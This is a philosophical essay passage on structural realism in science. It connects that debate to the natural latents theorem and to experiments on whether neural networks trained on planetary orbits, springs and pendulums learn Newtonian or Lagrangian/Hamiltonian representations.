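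Frigg and Votsis reply that one can sharply distinguish a relation's extension from its meaning. They take structure to be whatever one can know from the extension alone. The distinction is sharp, but Newman's objection applies to everything it counts as structure. Chakravartty's concrete structures escape the objection because they specify the relation. "Some relation orders these three things" becomes "height orders these three things", which could easily be false. But specifying the relation means including part of the things' nature.

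Psillos is therefore right, against Worrall, that knowledge of structure is informative only if it includes some knowledge of natures. But this does not make structure and nature the same. Chakravartty points out that things have their properties even when they are not interacting. An electron alone in empty space would still be charged, although it would have nothing to attract or repel.

### Is structure all there is?

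Worrall's position implies that the world contains things whose natures nobody can know. Ladyman and Steven French argued in the late 1990s that realists should change their ontology rather than accept this. In ontic structural realism, structure is fundamental, and in the most radical versions there are no individual things. On this view, science tells us only about structure because there is nothing more basic to find out.

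Their best-known argument comes from quantum mechanics. Suppose two marbles can each be in box a or box b. There are four arrangements, because having the first marble in a and the second in b differs from having them the other way round. If all four are equally likely, the marbles are in different boxes half the time. Now take two particles of the same kind and two quantum states, a and b. For bosons, such as photons, there are only three joint states. Both particles can be in a, both can be in b, or the pair can be in the state

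(|a⟩|b⟩ + |b⟩|a⟩) / √2,

where the first symbol in each product is for the first particle and the second is for the second. If these three are equally likely, the particles are in different states only a third of the time. For fermions, such as electrons, the only joint state is the one with a minus sign in place of the plus. Swapping the particles never produces a new physical state.

French and Michael Redhead showed in 1988 that in such states the two particles have the same probabilities for the result of every measurement, including position. According to a principle associated with Leibniz, two different things must differ in at least one property. If the principle is right, the particles are not individuals. If they are individuals, something that no measurement could reveal must make each of them the particle it is. Quantum mechanics is compatible with both views. Ladyman and French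 take this as a reason to treat relations, rather than individual objects, as basic.

The physics gives us reason to doubt that particles are like tiny marbles, but the conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Frigg and Votsis point out that physics also leaves open what properties fundamentally are, which is hardly a reason to stop believing in properties. A realist who cannot tell whether electrons are individuals can suspend judgement. The argument also depends on standard quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in David Bohm's version, particles might be distinguishable by their positions.

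Simon Saunders found a way to count electrons by their relations. Two electrons can be in a state where neither has a definite spin in any direction, yet their spins are certain to be opposite. Nothing can have a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two electrons, even though neither has a property the other lacks. Saunders did not think the argument extends to bosons, though others dispute this.

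A common objection to ontic structural realism is that relations need things to relate. If A is heavier than B, there must be an A and a B. Ladyman and Don Ross reply that the things always turn out to be structures too, as a proton turns out to be an arrangement of quarks. But nobody knows whether this analysis goes on forever, and if it ends, the objection applies to whatever it ends with. Michael Esfeld's moderate version avoids the difficulty by accepting that there are things, while holding that all their properties are relations to other things. Russell had objected to a similar idea in mathematics, arguing that if such objects are anything at all, they must be something in themselves. Saunders's example of the electrons makes Esfeld's view easier to accept, because it is a relation that shows there are two of them.

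Ladyman and Ross also say that Newman's objection does not affect their view, because they do not treat relations as lists. This is correct, but it means that ontic structural realists rely on more than mathematical structure, as they must, because mathematics alone leaves out physical differences. The equations of quantum field theory provably stay the same if one reverses every charge, swaps left and right, and reverses the direction of time. A world changed in this way would have the same mathematical structure as ours, but with positive and negative charges exchanged. Making relations fundamental also does not guarantee that the next theory will keep the same ones.

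### Bare structure and anchored structure

Newman thought that claims about structure are not trivial when they concern "a given, definite, relation". Such a structure is anchored, meaning that something besides the pattern itself determines which objects or relations have the pattern. In simple cases, we can easily calculate how much an anchor adds.

Suppose two judges each rank ten wines from best to worst. Any two rankings of ten things are isomorphic, so someone who learns only that the rankings have the same structure learns nothing about the judges' tastes. But if both judges tasted the same ten wines, one can match each wine in one ranking to the same wine in the other and check whether the order is the same. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, so complete agreement would be very unlikely by chance. Measures of similarity between trained neural networks often use shared items in this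 way, comparing how two networks arrange the same inputs.

Shared structure can be informative even when the objects differ, as long as the relation is fixed. In a village of ten people, there are 45 pairs who might or might not know each other, which allows about 12 million different patterns of acquaintance if we ignore who is who. If two such villages had the same complicated pattern, that would call for an explanation, even if nobody could say who in one village corresponds to whom in the other. But if "knows" could mean any relation at all, a match would be guaranteed.

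Newman's own solution was to tie the structure of the physical world to one relation that we know directly. He called it causal proximity and took it to mean something like happening close together in space and time. Votsis has defended Russell in a similar way. On his account, the relevant relation among sounds in the air is the one that causes us to hear some notes as higher than others. This picks out a particular relation, whatever it is like in itself, but only for someone who already understands causation.

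The measurable angles and brightness of light beams connect Fresnel's equations to the world, but only to the observable part that van Fraassen already accepts. Worrall also claims that something oscillates at right angles to the ray, which requires terms that apply beyond what people can observe. "At right angles" is one of them, since we learn what it means from visible things and then apply it to whatever oscillates in light. Worrall can therefore leave much about light unknown, including whether it needs a medium, but he has to know that whatever oscillates has a direction in space.

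Newman saw two problems with this kind of solution. We first learn about proximity from our own perceptions, but the concept then has to be general enough to apply inside an atom. And once we admit that we know one relation directly, someone may ask why we should not know other non-structural things in the same way. A structural realist can answer by admitting only the non-structural knowledge that a theory's successful predictions require, but deciding what they require raises the same problem that Psillos faced with Carnot's assumption that heat is never used up.

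## When must two learners that predict alike share a concept?

A learner here is any system that builds a predictive model from data, such as a scientist, a scientific community or a trained neural network. Two learners that observe the same world can check whether they agree by comparing their models' predictions one observation at a time, even if the models posit completely different things. Most such models contain latent variables, which are unobserved quantities posited to explain the observations. The amount of caloric in a body was a latent variable in Laplace's theory, and the density of the ether was one in Fresnel's.

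### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, describes abstraction as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away. For example, an astronomer working out how the Moon pulls on the Earth needs the Moon's mass and position but not the arrangement of its rocks. Wentworth observes that such summaries can be far shorter than a full description, and thinks science could not work as it does if this were rare. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

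In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth separates the claim that abstraction is mostly a matter of how the world is structured from the further claim that natural selection or training will organise the inside of a learner to match. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because the world could contain excellent short summaries that some successful learners never use.

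### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a learner can be sure that everyone who makes the same predictions has her concept in some form. In their setup, two learners, Alice and Bob, make predictions about two observations, X1 and X2, such as photographs of two parts of a scene. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2, but they may explain these probabilities using different latent variables.

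A variable L *mediates* between X1 and X2 if, once L is known, X1 gives no further information about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) P(X2 | L). The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one. The paper assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate, so each of them has fully explained how X1 and X2 are related.

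A variable R is *redundant* if you can work it out from either observation alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, since any one patch shows it. A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant.

The main theorem is that any mediating variable L determines any redundant variable R. If it did not, then for some value of L, R could be either 0 or 1, say with equal probability. X1 and X2 are independent given L, so they would give different values of R half the time. But they must always give the same value, because R is redundant. So each value of L must leave only one possible value of R.

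If Alice's variable is natural, then Bob's determines it, because his mediates and hers is redundant. Her variable's value can therefore be calculated from his. Only natural latents guarantee this for every mediating variable Bob might use. He could use X1 itself, since X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known. For the guarantee to hold, X1 must therefore determine Alice's variable, and by the same reasoning so must X2. This makes her variable redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

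Alice's own variable has to mediate between X1 and X2 because otherwise the guarantee would hold even for a constant such as the number 7, which can be calculated from anything but does not explain why X1 and X2 are related. When Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they differ only in how they label their values.

### Two toy cases

Let X1 = (T, A) and X2 = (T, B), where T, A and B are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. T is natural because both observations contain it and the remaining bits, A and B, are independent given T.

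Bob might believe in four kinds of object, numbered 0 to 3, where the number is 2T + A. His number also mediates, since it determines X1 completely. Alice can recover T from it, because T is 0 when the number is 0 or 1, and 1 when the number is 2 or 3. Bob's four kinds are therefore subdivisions of Alice's two. If he used only A, he could not explain why the first bits of X1 and X2 always match.

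Now let X1 and X2 be noisy copies of a fair bit T, each flipped 10 per cent of the time independently of the other. T still mediates, but neither copy settles its value. Information theorists measure the remaining doubt in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit of doubt and a certainty has none. Here each copy leaves

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

of doubt about T, so T is not natural. Bob can do without it. In his model, X1 is a fair coin toss and X2 is a copy of X1 with an 18 per cent error rate. Both models imply that X1 and X2 match 82 per cent of the time, so no amount of this data could favour one over the other, although Alice believes in a hidden common cause and Bob does not. Alice cannot find a better variable either. All four combinations of X1 and X2 can occur, so nothing except a constant can be worked out with certainty from both.

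Richer observations can ensure that Bob's latent variable nearly determines T. If X1 and X2 each contained nine noisy copies of T instead of one, a majority vote among the nine would be wrong less than once in a thousand times, leaving at most about 0.01 bits of doubt about T. By an approximate form of the theorem, if X1 and X2 each leave at most e bits of doubt about a variable, then any exact mediator leaves at most 2e bits. Bob's latent variable therefore leaves at most 0.02 bits of doubt about T. With single copies the limit is 0.94 bits, which is barely informative because T has only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with.

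Wentworth and Lorell consider a similar case in which Carol knows nothing about a coin's bias and flips it in two batches of 1,000. Seeing the second batch leaves her with about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or tails. By the theorem, knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are very nearly fair.

### Temperature in a gas

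The paper's physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. X1 and X2 are the detailed states of two portions of the gas that are not too close together. Either portion gives a very good estimate of the temperature. Collisions between molecules scramble almost everything else, so given the temperature, the details of one portion provide practically no further information about the other. Temperature is therefore approximately natural.

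The approximation is better for larger portions. In a simple gas, the energies of N molecules determine the temperature with a relative error of about √(2/(3N)). A cubic millimetre of gas at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, so the error is one or two millionths of a degree. With 100 molecules, the error is about 8 per cent, or 24 degrees.

No portion determines the temperature exactly, so only a rounded temperature can pass the test. Researchers have therefore also studied a weaker, "stochastic" kind of natural latent, which requires only that someone who has seen one observation learns nothing more about the variable from the other. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a mirror that fogs up at roughly the temperatures that give you goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror,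 you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you can't learn the exact temperature from either. You can learn from either one whether the temperature is in the range for fog, and that yes-or-no variable is natural in the strict sense.

The post, published in 2025, announced a proof that wherever a variable approximately passes the weaker test, another approximately passes the strict one. One step turned out to be invalid. In August 2026 David Lorell, Wentworth's co-author, used language models to produce a new proof, which a computer has checked. It shows that the total error on the strict test is at most a fixed multiple of the total error on the weaker one. The multiple was 1,771 at first, and others soon reduced it to 96, though numerical experiments suggest that the true value is about 2. The proof settles the question in principle, but it is not yet much use with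 noisy data, because with a multiple of 96, an error of 0.01 bits on the weaker test could still become almost a whole bit on the strict one.

### Would caloric or the ether have passed?

Laplace could not inspect the states of molecules, but he had thermometers. Let X1 and X2 be the readings of two good thermometers in the same bath of water. Each gives the temperature to within a small error, and the errors are independent. Anyone who fully explained why the readings agree therefore needed a variable that determines the temperature, whether they thought heat was a fluid or a motion. This was already true when physicists believed in caloric, and they kept the concept of temperature after they gave caloric up.

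The total caloric in a body does not pass the test. Suppose we heat some air until both its pressure and its volume have doubled. The air absorbs about 12 per cent more heat if we heat it first at fixed volume and then at fixed pressure than if we reverse the order. It ends up in the same state either way, so no measurement of the air could reveal how much heat it absorbed.

A narrower quantity does pass. When a hot body warms a cold one and neither does any work, the heat that leaves one equals the heat that enters the other. If a kilogram of water cools by 10 degrees while warming another two kilograms by 5 degrees, we can calculate from either change that 10 kilocalories moved from the first to the second. Physicists still measure heat this way, as Laplace and Lavoisier did.

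The test doesn't apply to the ether's existence. In Fresnel's theory the ether was present in every possible observation, so the theorem treats its presence as a constant. The ether's density did vary in Fresnel's theory, but not in MacCullagh's, which gave the same laws of reflection, so nobody could have worked out Fresnel's densities from the reflected light.

An experimenter can find the refractive index n of glass from the angle at which the glass bends a ray, or from the fraction F of light that it reflects head-on, because n = (1 + √F) / (1 − √F). If the glass reflects 4 per cent, n is 1.2 / 0.8, or 1.5. This number carried over from Fresnel's theory to Maxwell's, but the account of what it measures changed. For Fresnel, its square was a ratio of ether densities, while in Maxwell's theory the square measures how strongly the glass responds to an electric field.

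Schurz's theorem, which matched "rich in phlogiston" with electropositivity, uses much the same logic as Wentworth and Lorell's, but without probabilities. Theirs also gives a way to measure how much the guarantee weakens when the observations are unreliable.

### Structure, ontology or a recoverable quantity

In all these cases, a quantity carries over that people can recover from the data in more than one way. Sharing it doesn't require sharing an ontology, because two people can agree on every temperature and disagree about what heat is. But the quantity is more than the bare structure that Newman attacked, because it is tied to particular observations, so Bob can check his translation of Alice's word "temperature" against the same thermometers.

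An empiricist can accept almost all of this. If people can observe X1 and X2, and either one determines the natural latent, then van Fraassen can believe in the latent. In the gas example, X1 and X2 are states of molecules, so the theorem applies to something nobody can observe directly, but only for learners who already agree that molecules exist and on how they behave. The theorem therefore cannot show that two people who share only observations must share a belief in unobservable things. Alice's hidden bit T, known only through one noisy copy in each observation, is much closer to what realists and their critics argue about, but it does not meet the theorem's conditions.

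The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the two learners share a concept. Suppose Bob's latent variable is the record of Carol's first 1,000 coin flips. The record determines which side came up more often, but Bob may never have thought of counting. The theorem doesn't limit how hard the calculation can be, either. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, but they can be extremely hard to find.

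Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that learners will tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a learner that can pass only limited information between parts of its model has a reason to represent it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a learner that must cope with missing or faulty inputs has a reason to track it. The natural abstraction hypothesis depends on this argument, which is plausible but not a theorem.

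### When the predictions change

The theorem can apply across a scientific revolution, even though revolutions change predictions, because Alice and Bob only have to agree about X1 and X2. Suppose Alice is a Newtonian, Bob follows Einstein, and X1 and X2 are the orbits of the Earth and Venus. On both theories, the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun divided by the square of its period is very nearly proportional to the Sun's mass. Measured in Earth distances and Earth years, this ratio is 1 for the Earth and 0.723³ / 0.615² for Venus, which is also 1 to within a tenth of a per cent. Either orbit therefore gives the Sun's mass, and the Sun's mass survived the change of theory. The theorem does not guarantee that a force acting across empty space would also survive.

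Even in this case, the two theories agree only approximately. Wentworth has acknowledged that the results can fail when learners' predictions differ slightly, but a lemma in the paper's appendix covers the mildest disagreements. If Alice expects the observations to provide, on average, e bits of evidence for her predictions over Bob's, the disagreement adds at most e bits of uncertainty to the guarantee.

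The slow turning of Mercury's orbit shows how quickly a small difference between two theories' predictions can grow into strong evidence. If astronomers can locate the orbit's nearest point to the Sun to within one arcsecond, the difference between Einstein's prediction and Newton's after a single orbit provides less than a hundredth of a bit of evidence. After a century the difference is 43 arcseconds, and one measurement provides more than 1,300 bits. Whether two theories agree closely enough for the guarantee to hold therefore depends on how much data X1 and X2 contain.

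The same difficulty arises for neural networks, because two networks trained on different samples rarely predict exactly alike. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) examines whether such networks should still share some internal structure. It models what a network has learned about its surroundings as a transducer, a machine that turns a sequence of inputs into outputs while updating an internal state. It then looks for forms of convergence that allow for slight differences in inputs and outputs. One reason it reviews for expecting convergence is that fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle one.

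### Who divides up the observations?

Alice and Bob must also agree on what counts as X1 and what counts as X2. In the first toy case, the data consist of two copies of T, plus A and B. If another learner groups the two copies of T as one observation and A and B as the other, the two observations are independent. A latent variable then has nothing to explain, and T is no longer natural.

Wentworth answers that physics supplies a way to divide the data. Things mostly affect what is near them in space and time, so a learner has little reason to combine data from scattered places. This is reasonable for the two portions of gas, but it does not settle every case. Physicists often describe a group of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, which mixes information from all of them. Scientific revolutions can also change the divisions. A Newtonian can treat the state of the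 whole world at one moment as a single observation, but relativity has no absolute simultaneity to define such a moment.

Critics of the gas example say that physicists impose its macroscopic variables on the molecules instead of finding them there. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists have to group its possible molecular states, a step known as coarse-graining, and the laws governing the molecules do not determine how coarse the groups should be. An observer with different instruments or interests might group the states differently. Someone who cared only about the position of one molecule would learn nothing about it from the temperature or pressure.

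Defenders reply that unless this person can measure the molecules with extreme precision, the ordinary macroscopic variables are still her best summary of where the molecule will be later. A tiny error in a molecule's path grows roughly a hundredfold at each collision, and a molecule in air collides several billion times a second. Ten collisions therefore multiply the error by about 10²⁰ in a couple of nanoseconds.

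This is a good answer about goals, but it doesn't remove the dependence on instruments, and Wentworth has accepted that what a learner can observe affects which summaries are natural for it. The figures for the gas support this, since temperature is natural for observers who deal in cubic millimetres but hardly natural for one who deals in portions of 100 molecules. However, portions ranging from a cubic millimetre to half the container all give the same variable, so the observer's choice of scale makes no difference over an enormous range.

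### Is this convergent realism again?

Critics have also charged that the natural abstraction hypothesis is convergent realism in the vocabulary of information theory. Putnam and Boyd held that successive theories approach the truth, while Wentworth hypothesizes that different learners arrive at the same natural latents. On this reading, natural latents serve the same purpose as bridge laws, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel used in 1961 to connect the vocabulary of an old theory with that of the theory that explains it.

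The charge is fair against the hypothesis but less fair against the theorem. Putnam inferred from the success of electron theory that "electron" refers. The theorem doesn't support that kind of inference, since Alice's noisy bit predicts perfectly well and still fails the test for a natural latent. Scientists can also apply this test before they know what the next theory will be, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest using it to check whether a concept is likely to carry forward. Unlike Psillos's test for essential assumptions, the theorem covers every mediating variable, including those nobody has thought of, as long as the new theory keeps the relevant predictions. The result is safer than anything selective realists have offered, but it supports much less of what they want to believe.

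The hypothesis goes further, implying that the world is full of natural latents and that very different learners will find them. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when learners converge, this is almost entirely because the learners are alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue. Learners with different goals may also diverge even if they see the same thing. The post's example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while another scores for a white rim and a black centre. According to the post, if both have limited memory, the first will form the concept of a top half and the second the concept of a rim.

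The example is less damaging to the theory of natural latents than it looks, because the board starts random. No part of it gives information about another part, so neither the top half nor the rim corresponds to anything redundant in the data. A reader of the post pointed out that if both players used the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. The example still counts against any version of the hypothesis in which learners use only natural concepts.

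A defender of the hypothesis replied to the post that learners need to share most of their environment, but not their senses, constraints or goals. People cannot see infrared light, for example, but they acquired the concept once they could build instruments that detect it. The defender added that the hypothesis would be clearly refuted if learners with different goals or constraints failed to converge, provided that they were capable enough and had reason to develop general abilities. That proviso could make the hypothesis impossible to refute. Laudan made a similar complaint about realists, who he said could protect themselves by deciding which sciences were mature. A defender of the hypothesis could always say that a learner without some supposedly natural concept was not yet capable enough. Testers can prevent this by measuring how well each learner predicts before they look at its concepts.

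## Do networks trained on physical systems learn the same theory?

Classical mechanics is a good domain for measuring how well a learner predicts before examining its concepts, because researchers know the correct law of motion and can simulate as much data as they want. The law can be written correctly in several ways, so two neural networks could both be right about a pendulum and still have quite different internal representations.

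### One motion, two formulations

Suppose a spring pulls a weight of mass m back towards its resting place with a force kx, where x is the weight's displacement. Newton's second law gives ma = −kx, where a is the acceleration. Joseph-Louis Lagrange and, in the nineteenth century, William Rowan Hamilton each found a way to derive the same motion from a single function, without using forces.

Lagrange's function is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, L = ½mv² − ½kx². Its rule is that ∂L/∂v, the rate at which L grows with the velocity v, changes over time at the rate ∂L/∂x. Here ∂L/∂v is mv and ∂L/∂x is −kx, so the rule gives Newton's equation, ma = −kx. Hamilton's function is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy, written with the momentum p instead of the velocity, H = p²/2m + ½kx². Its two rules are that the position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p, which is p/m, and that the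 momentum changes at the rate −∂H/∂x, which is −kx. Together they also give Newton's equation. The relation H = pv − L converts either function into the other. *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) proves that both formulations are equivalent to Newton's whenever the forces come from a potential energy.

*Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) treats whether two theories have the same content as a separate question from whether they make the same predictions. It asks whether Lagrange merely re-expressed Newton's theory. Jill North argued in 2009 that Hamilton's formulation needs less mathematical structure than Lagrange's and so is the better guide to the structure of the world. Erik Curiel replied in 2014 with *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*. *Respecting Boundaries* (2023) points out that deciding whether two theories are equivalent is closely connected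 with deciding what structure they have.

For the spring, at least, the difference looks like one of formulation, because the translation is exact and loses nothing. A structural realist who accepts this cannot identify the structure with the function, since L and H are different functions. Even within Lagrange's formulation, the motion may not determine the function. According to *Not so Classical Mechanics*, some systems allow infinitely many inequivalent Lagrangians for the same paths. For example, L = ½v² and L = eᵛ both imply that a particle with no forces on it has zero acceleration.

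### A thousand small networks

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, train networks without fixing the formulation in advance. Each network receives the position and velocity of an object in a simulated system and predicts its acceleration. For each system, the network learns a function S, which may resemble L, H or neither. A final layer, shared by all the systems, then computes a weighted sum of 172 candidate terms built from S and its derivatives. The possible combinations include both Lagrange's rule and Hamilton's.

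For the spring alone, one term is enough, because the acceleration is just −x in suitable units. One network nevertheless kept 42 terms with significant weights. Most of them were equivalent. If S is quadratic, as L and H are for a spring, its second derivatives are constants, so multiplying x by any of them gives a multiple of x. The data therefore gave no basis for choosing among these terms.

Fu and colleagues then added a pendulum, a body under gravity and a relativistic spring, one after another. On a pendulum the second derivatives change with the angle, so terms that had been interchangeable began to give different answers. In one network they examined closely, the number of distinct terms in use fell from 20 to 6 for the spring, from 12 to 7 for the pendulum and from 10 to 5 for gravity. They also trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The average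 number of significant terms fell as they added systems, though it was still above six after six systems. With each addition, fewer networks had been accurate at every stage, but some that had failed on an easy system recovered after training on a harder one. Networks that started with the spring continued to favour terms containing x, while those that started with harder systems relied more on velocity and the slope of S.

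Fu and colleagues answer yes, with caveats, to the question in their paper's title. They trained 50 networks on each of the first four systems separately and found that the weights varied a great deal. They then reduced each network's 172 terms to the single combination that varied most across the data. These combinations correlated strongly between networks, apart from occasional reversals of sign. According to an appendix, however, the combination is mostly the true acceleration for these four systems. Any two accurate networks must agree on the acceleration, so the high correlations are weak evidence of a shared theory.

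Fu and colleagues checked whether each network's S combined kinetic and potential energy with the same sign, as the Hamiltonian H does, or with opposite signs, as the Lagrangian L does. After training on the spring and the pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the networks were Hamiltonian-like. They shifted towards Lagrangian-like functions as training moved on to gravity and later systems. Among the 172 terms, the researchers found no third description that worked as well.

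They also caution against reading too much into this, because the networks received velocities and Hamilton's rules need momentum. For a relativistic spring moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light, treating the rate of change of momentum (for a unit mass) as the acceleration would give nearly twice the right answer. The choice of inputs therefore ruled out Hamilton's formulation on the harder systems, but it doesn't explain why the shift began with gravity, where the simulated body has a mass of 1 and its momentum and velocity are the same number.

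### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force

Those networks had the machinery for differentiating an energy-like function built in. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a general-purpose network no such help. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million adjustable weights. On systems it had never met, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

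Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. To test whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues devised a four-step inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way when others would fit them equally well.

1. Choose a theory and list the quantities that matter according to it, which together make up the state. For Newtonian orbits these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
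2. Invent many small tasks in which the correct output depends only on the state.
3. Train a copy of the network a little further on each task, which is called fine-tuning, and record its outputs for new inputs.
4. Compare these outputs with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly.

If the network's bias matches the theory, inputs with similar states should get similar outputs from one task to the next, and inputs with different states should usually get different ones. Over 100 tasks, the transformer often did the reverse.

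Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then used a formula-searching program to find the law its predictions followed. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between the two bodies. For five random samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. From the oracle's answers, the program found Newton's law every time. The orbit of a light planet doesn't depend on the planet's own mass, so no learner could calculate the force from the orbit alone. The researchers therefore supplied the force at two points on each test orbit, so the learner only had to work out how the force changed with distance.

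Three language models from 2025 also did badly at filling in missing forces from ten examples per solar system. That test was small, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

A second experiment, with the board game Othello, suggests that such networks instead merge states that their training does not require them to distinguish. Networks trained on records of games chose legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the networks made mistakes, but the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones.

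The probe tests a network on something other than what it was trained to predict, much as realists demand that a theory make novel predictions. The transformer succeeded with orbits but not on the probe, so its success with orbits does not show that it had found Newton's law.

### Was the force there all along?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and attributed its result to the fine-tuning. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to estimate the force. On unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a similar sum of the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. All the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and Internò and colleagues argue that training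 on such narrow data erased information about speed and distance.

But a probe can read a quantity from a network that doesn't use it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum and found that a linear probe could read the pendulum's energy almost perfectly. When they overwrote the energy reading with the value from a different swing, the network's prediction hardly changed. When they used the same internal activity to predict how high the pendulum would swing, overwriting the energy changed the prediction as expected.

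This doesn't show that the force was unused in the orbit network. A network can predict a pendulum's next position without its energy, but a Newtonian calculation of an orbit needs the force. Settling the matter would require overwriting the orbit network's encoding of the force and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes to match. The two results are compatible. The trained transformer contained a good deal of information about the force but did not rely on it when it had to learn something new.

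### Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and at the start of training the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of any other two bins. After training, a linear probe recovered a bin's location with an R² of only 0.86, and a network that represents distances this imprecisely is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

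Liu and colleagues first gave the network continuous coordinates instead of bins. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this and made the predictions better than those of networks that used bins. But the force did not emerge clearly until they also limited the network's input to the last two positions instead of the last 100.

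| Positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network learned the lengths of the ellipse's axes and the direction in which it points, as Kepler might have done. The reason two positions favour Newton is that, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)².

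The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The network has to supply the acceleration a, which is directly determined by gravity at the planet's current position.

The network that learned ellipses predicted better over long stretches, because 100 noisy positions determine an orbit more reliably than two. Anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy would have chosen Kepler's geometry. Newton's law implies the ellipses, so Kepler's geometry isn't a false theory, but it is a narrower one. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

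The result also depends on a simplification, because every orbit in their data had the same sun, whereas the stars in Vafa and colleagues' data ranged from half to five times the sun's mass. Two positions cannot show whether a star is heavy or light. The researchers who chose the restriction also knew in advance that Newton's equation needs only two positions. Van Fraassen complains that structural realists identify the structure by looking at what survived, and a similar complaint applies here. It has less force if the restriction is seen as a general preference for explaining things by the immediate past, which a scientist could adopt without having heard of gravity.

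### What stays the same across environments

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) uses structural realism to argue for a different way of training. Language models learn to give high probability to text like their training text. If the claim that Berlin is the capital of France appeared often enough in that text, "Berlin" would become the likely answer but would still be false. So likelihood in one body of data is a poor test of truth. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer or measuring method. Poincaré and Worrall argued that relations are what stays the same when theories change. Lopez-Paz concludes that a learner should look for relations that hold in every environment, where an environment is a situation that produces data in its own way.

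In a numerical example of the proposal, X₁ could stand for rainfall, Y for the harvest and X₂ for grain exports, with each country as a separate environment. X₁ has a standard deviation of e, which differs between environments. Y is X₁ plus noise with the same standard deviation, and X₂ is Y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁, whatever e is. The best prediction from both X₁ and X₂ is (X₁ + e²X₂) / (1 + e²), which changes with e. When e is 1, adding X₂ halves the average squared error, so a learner that minimises error will use exports to predict the harvest, although exports do not cause it.

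If that learner moves to a calmer environment, where e is 0.1, its squared error is about 25 times that of the simple rule. But where e is 3, its error is less than a third of the simple rule's. The simple, invariant rule correctly describes how Y comes about in every environment, but it is not always the better predictor. This fits Lopez-Paz's view that truth and predictive success do not always go together, but weakens the further claim that invariant rules predict well in every environment.

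Invariant risk minimisation, a training method that Lopez-Paz helped develop in 2019, looks for such rules automatically. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that the evidence that it works better than ordinary training is limited. The new proposal is to ask a language model the same question from several perspectives and keep what the answers have in common. This proposal is still a sketch, and it cannot catch an error that appears throughout the model's training text.

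The argument also depends on which transformations count as admissible. Nozick thought that science discovers these along with the facts, so the set of admissible transformations can change. Lengths and time intervals were invariant in Newtonian physics, but in relativity they depend on the observer's motion. A pessimist could therefore draw up a list of abandoned invariants to go with Laudan's list of abandoned entities. The structural realist can give the usual answer, since lengths are very nearly invariant at low speeds, but that answer implies that an invariant found so far may hold only within the range of conditions tested. Natural latents have a similar weakness, because someone has to decide how to divide up the data.

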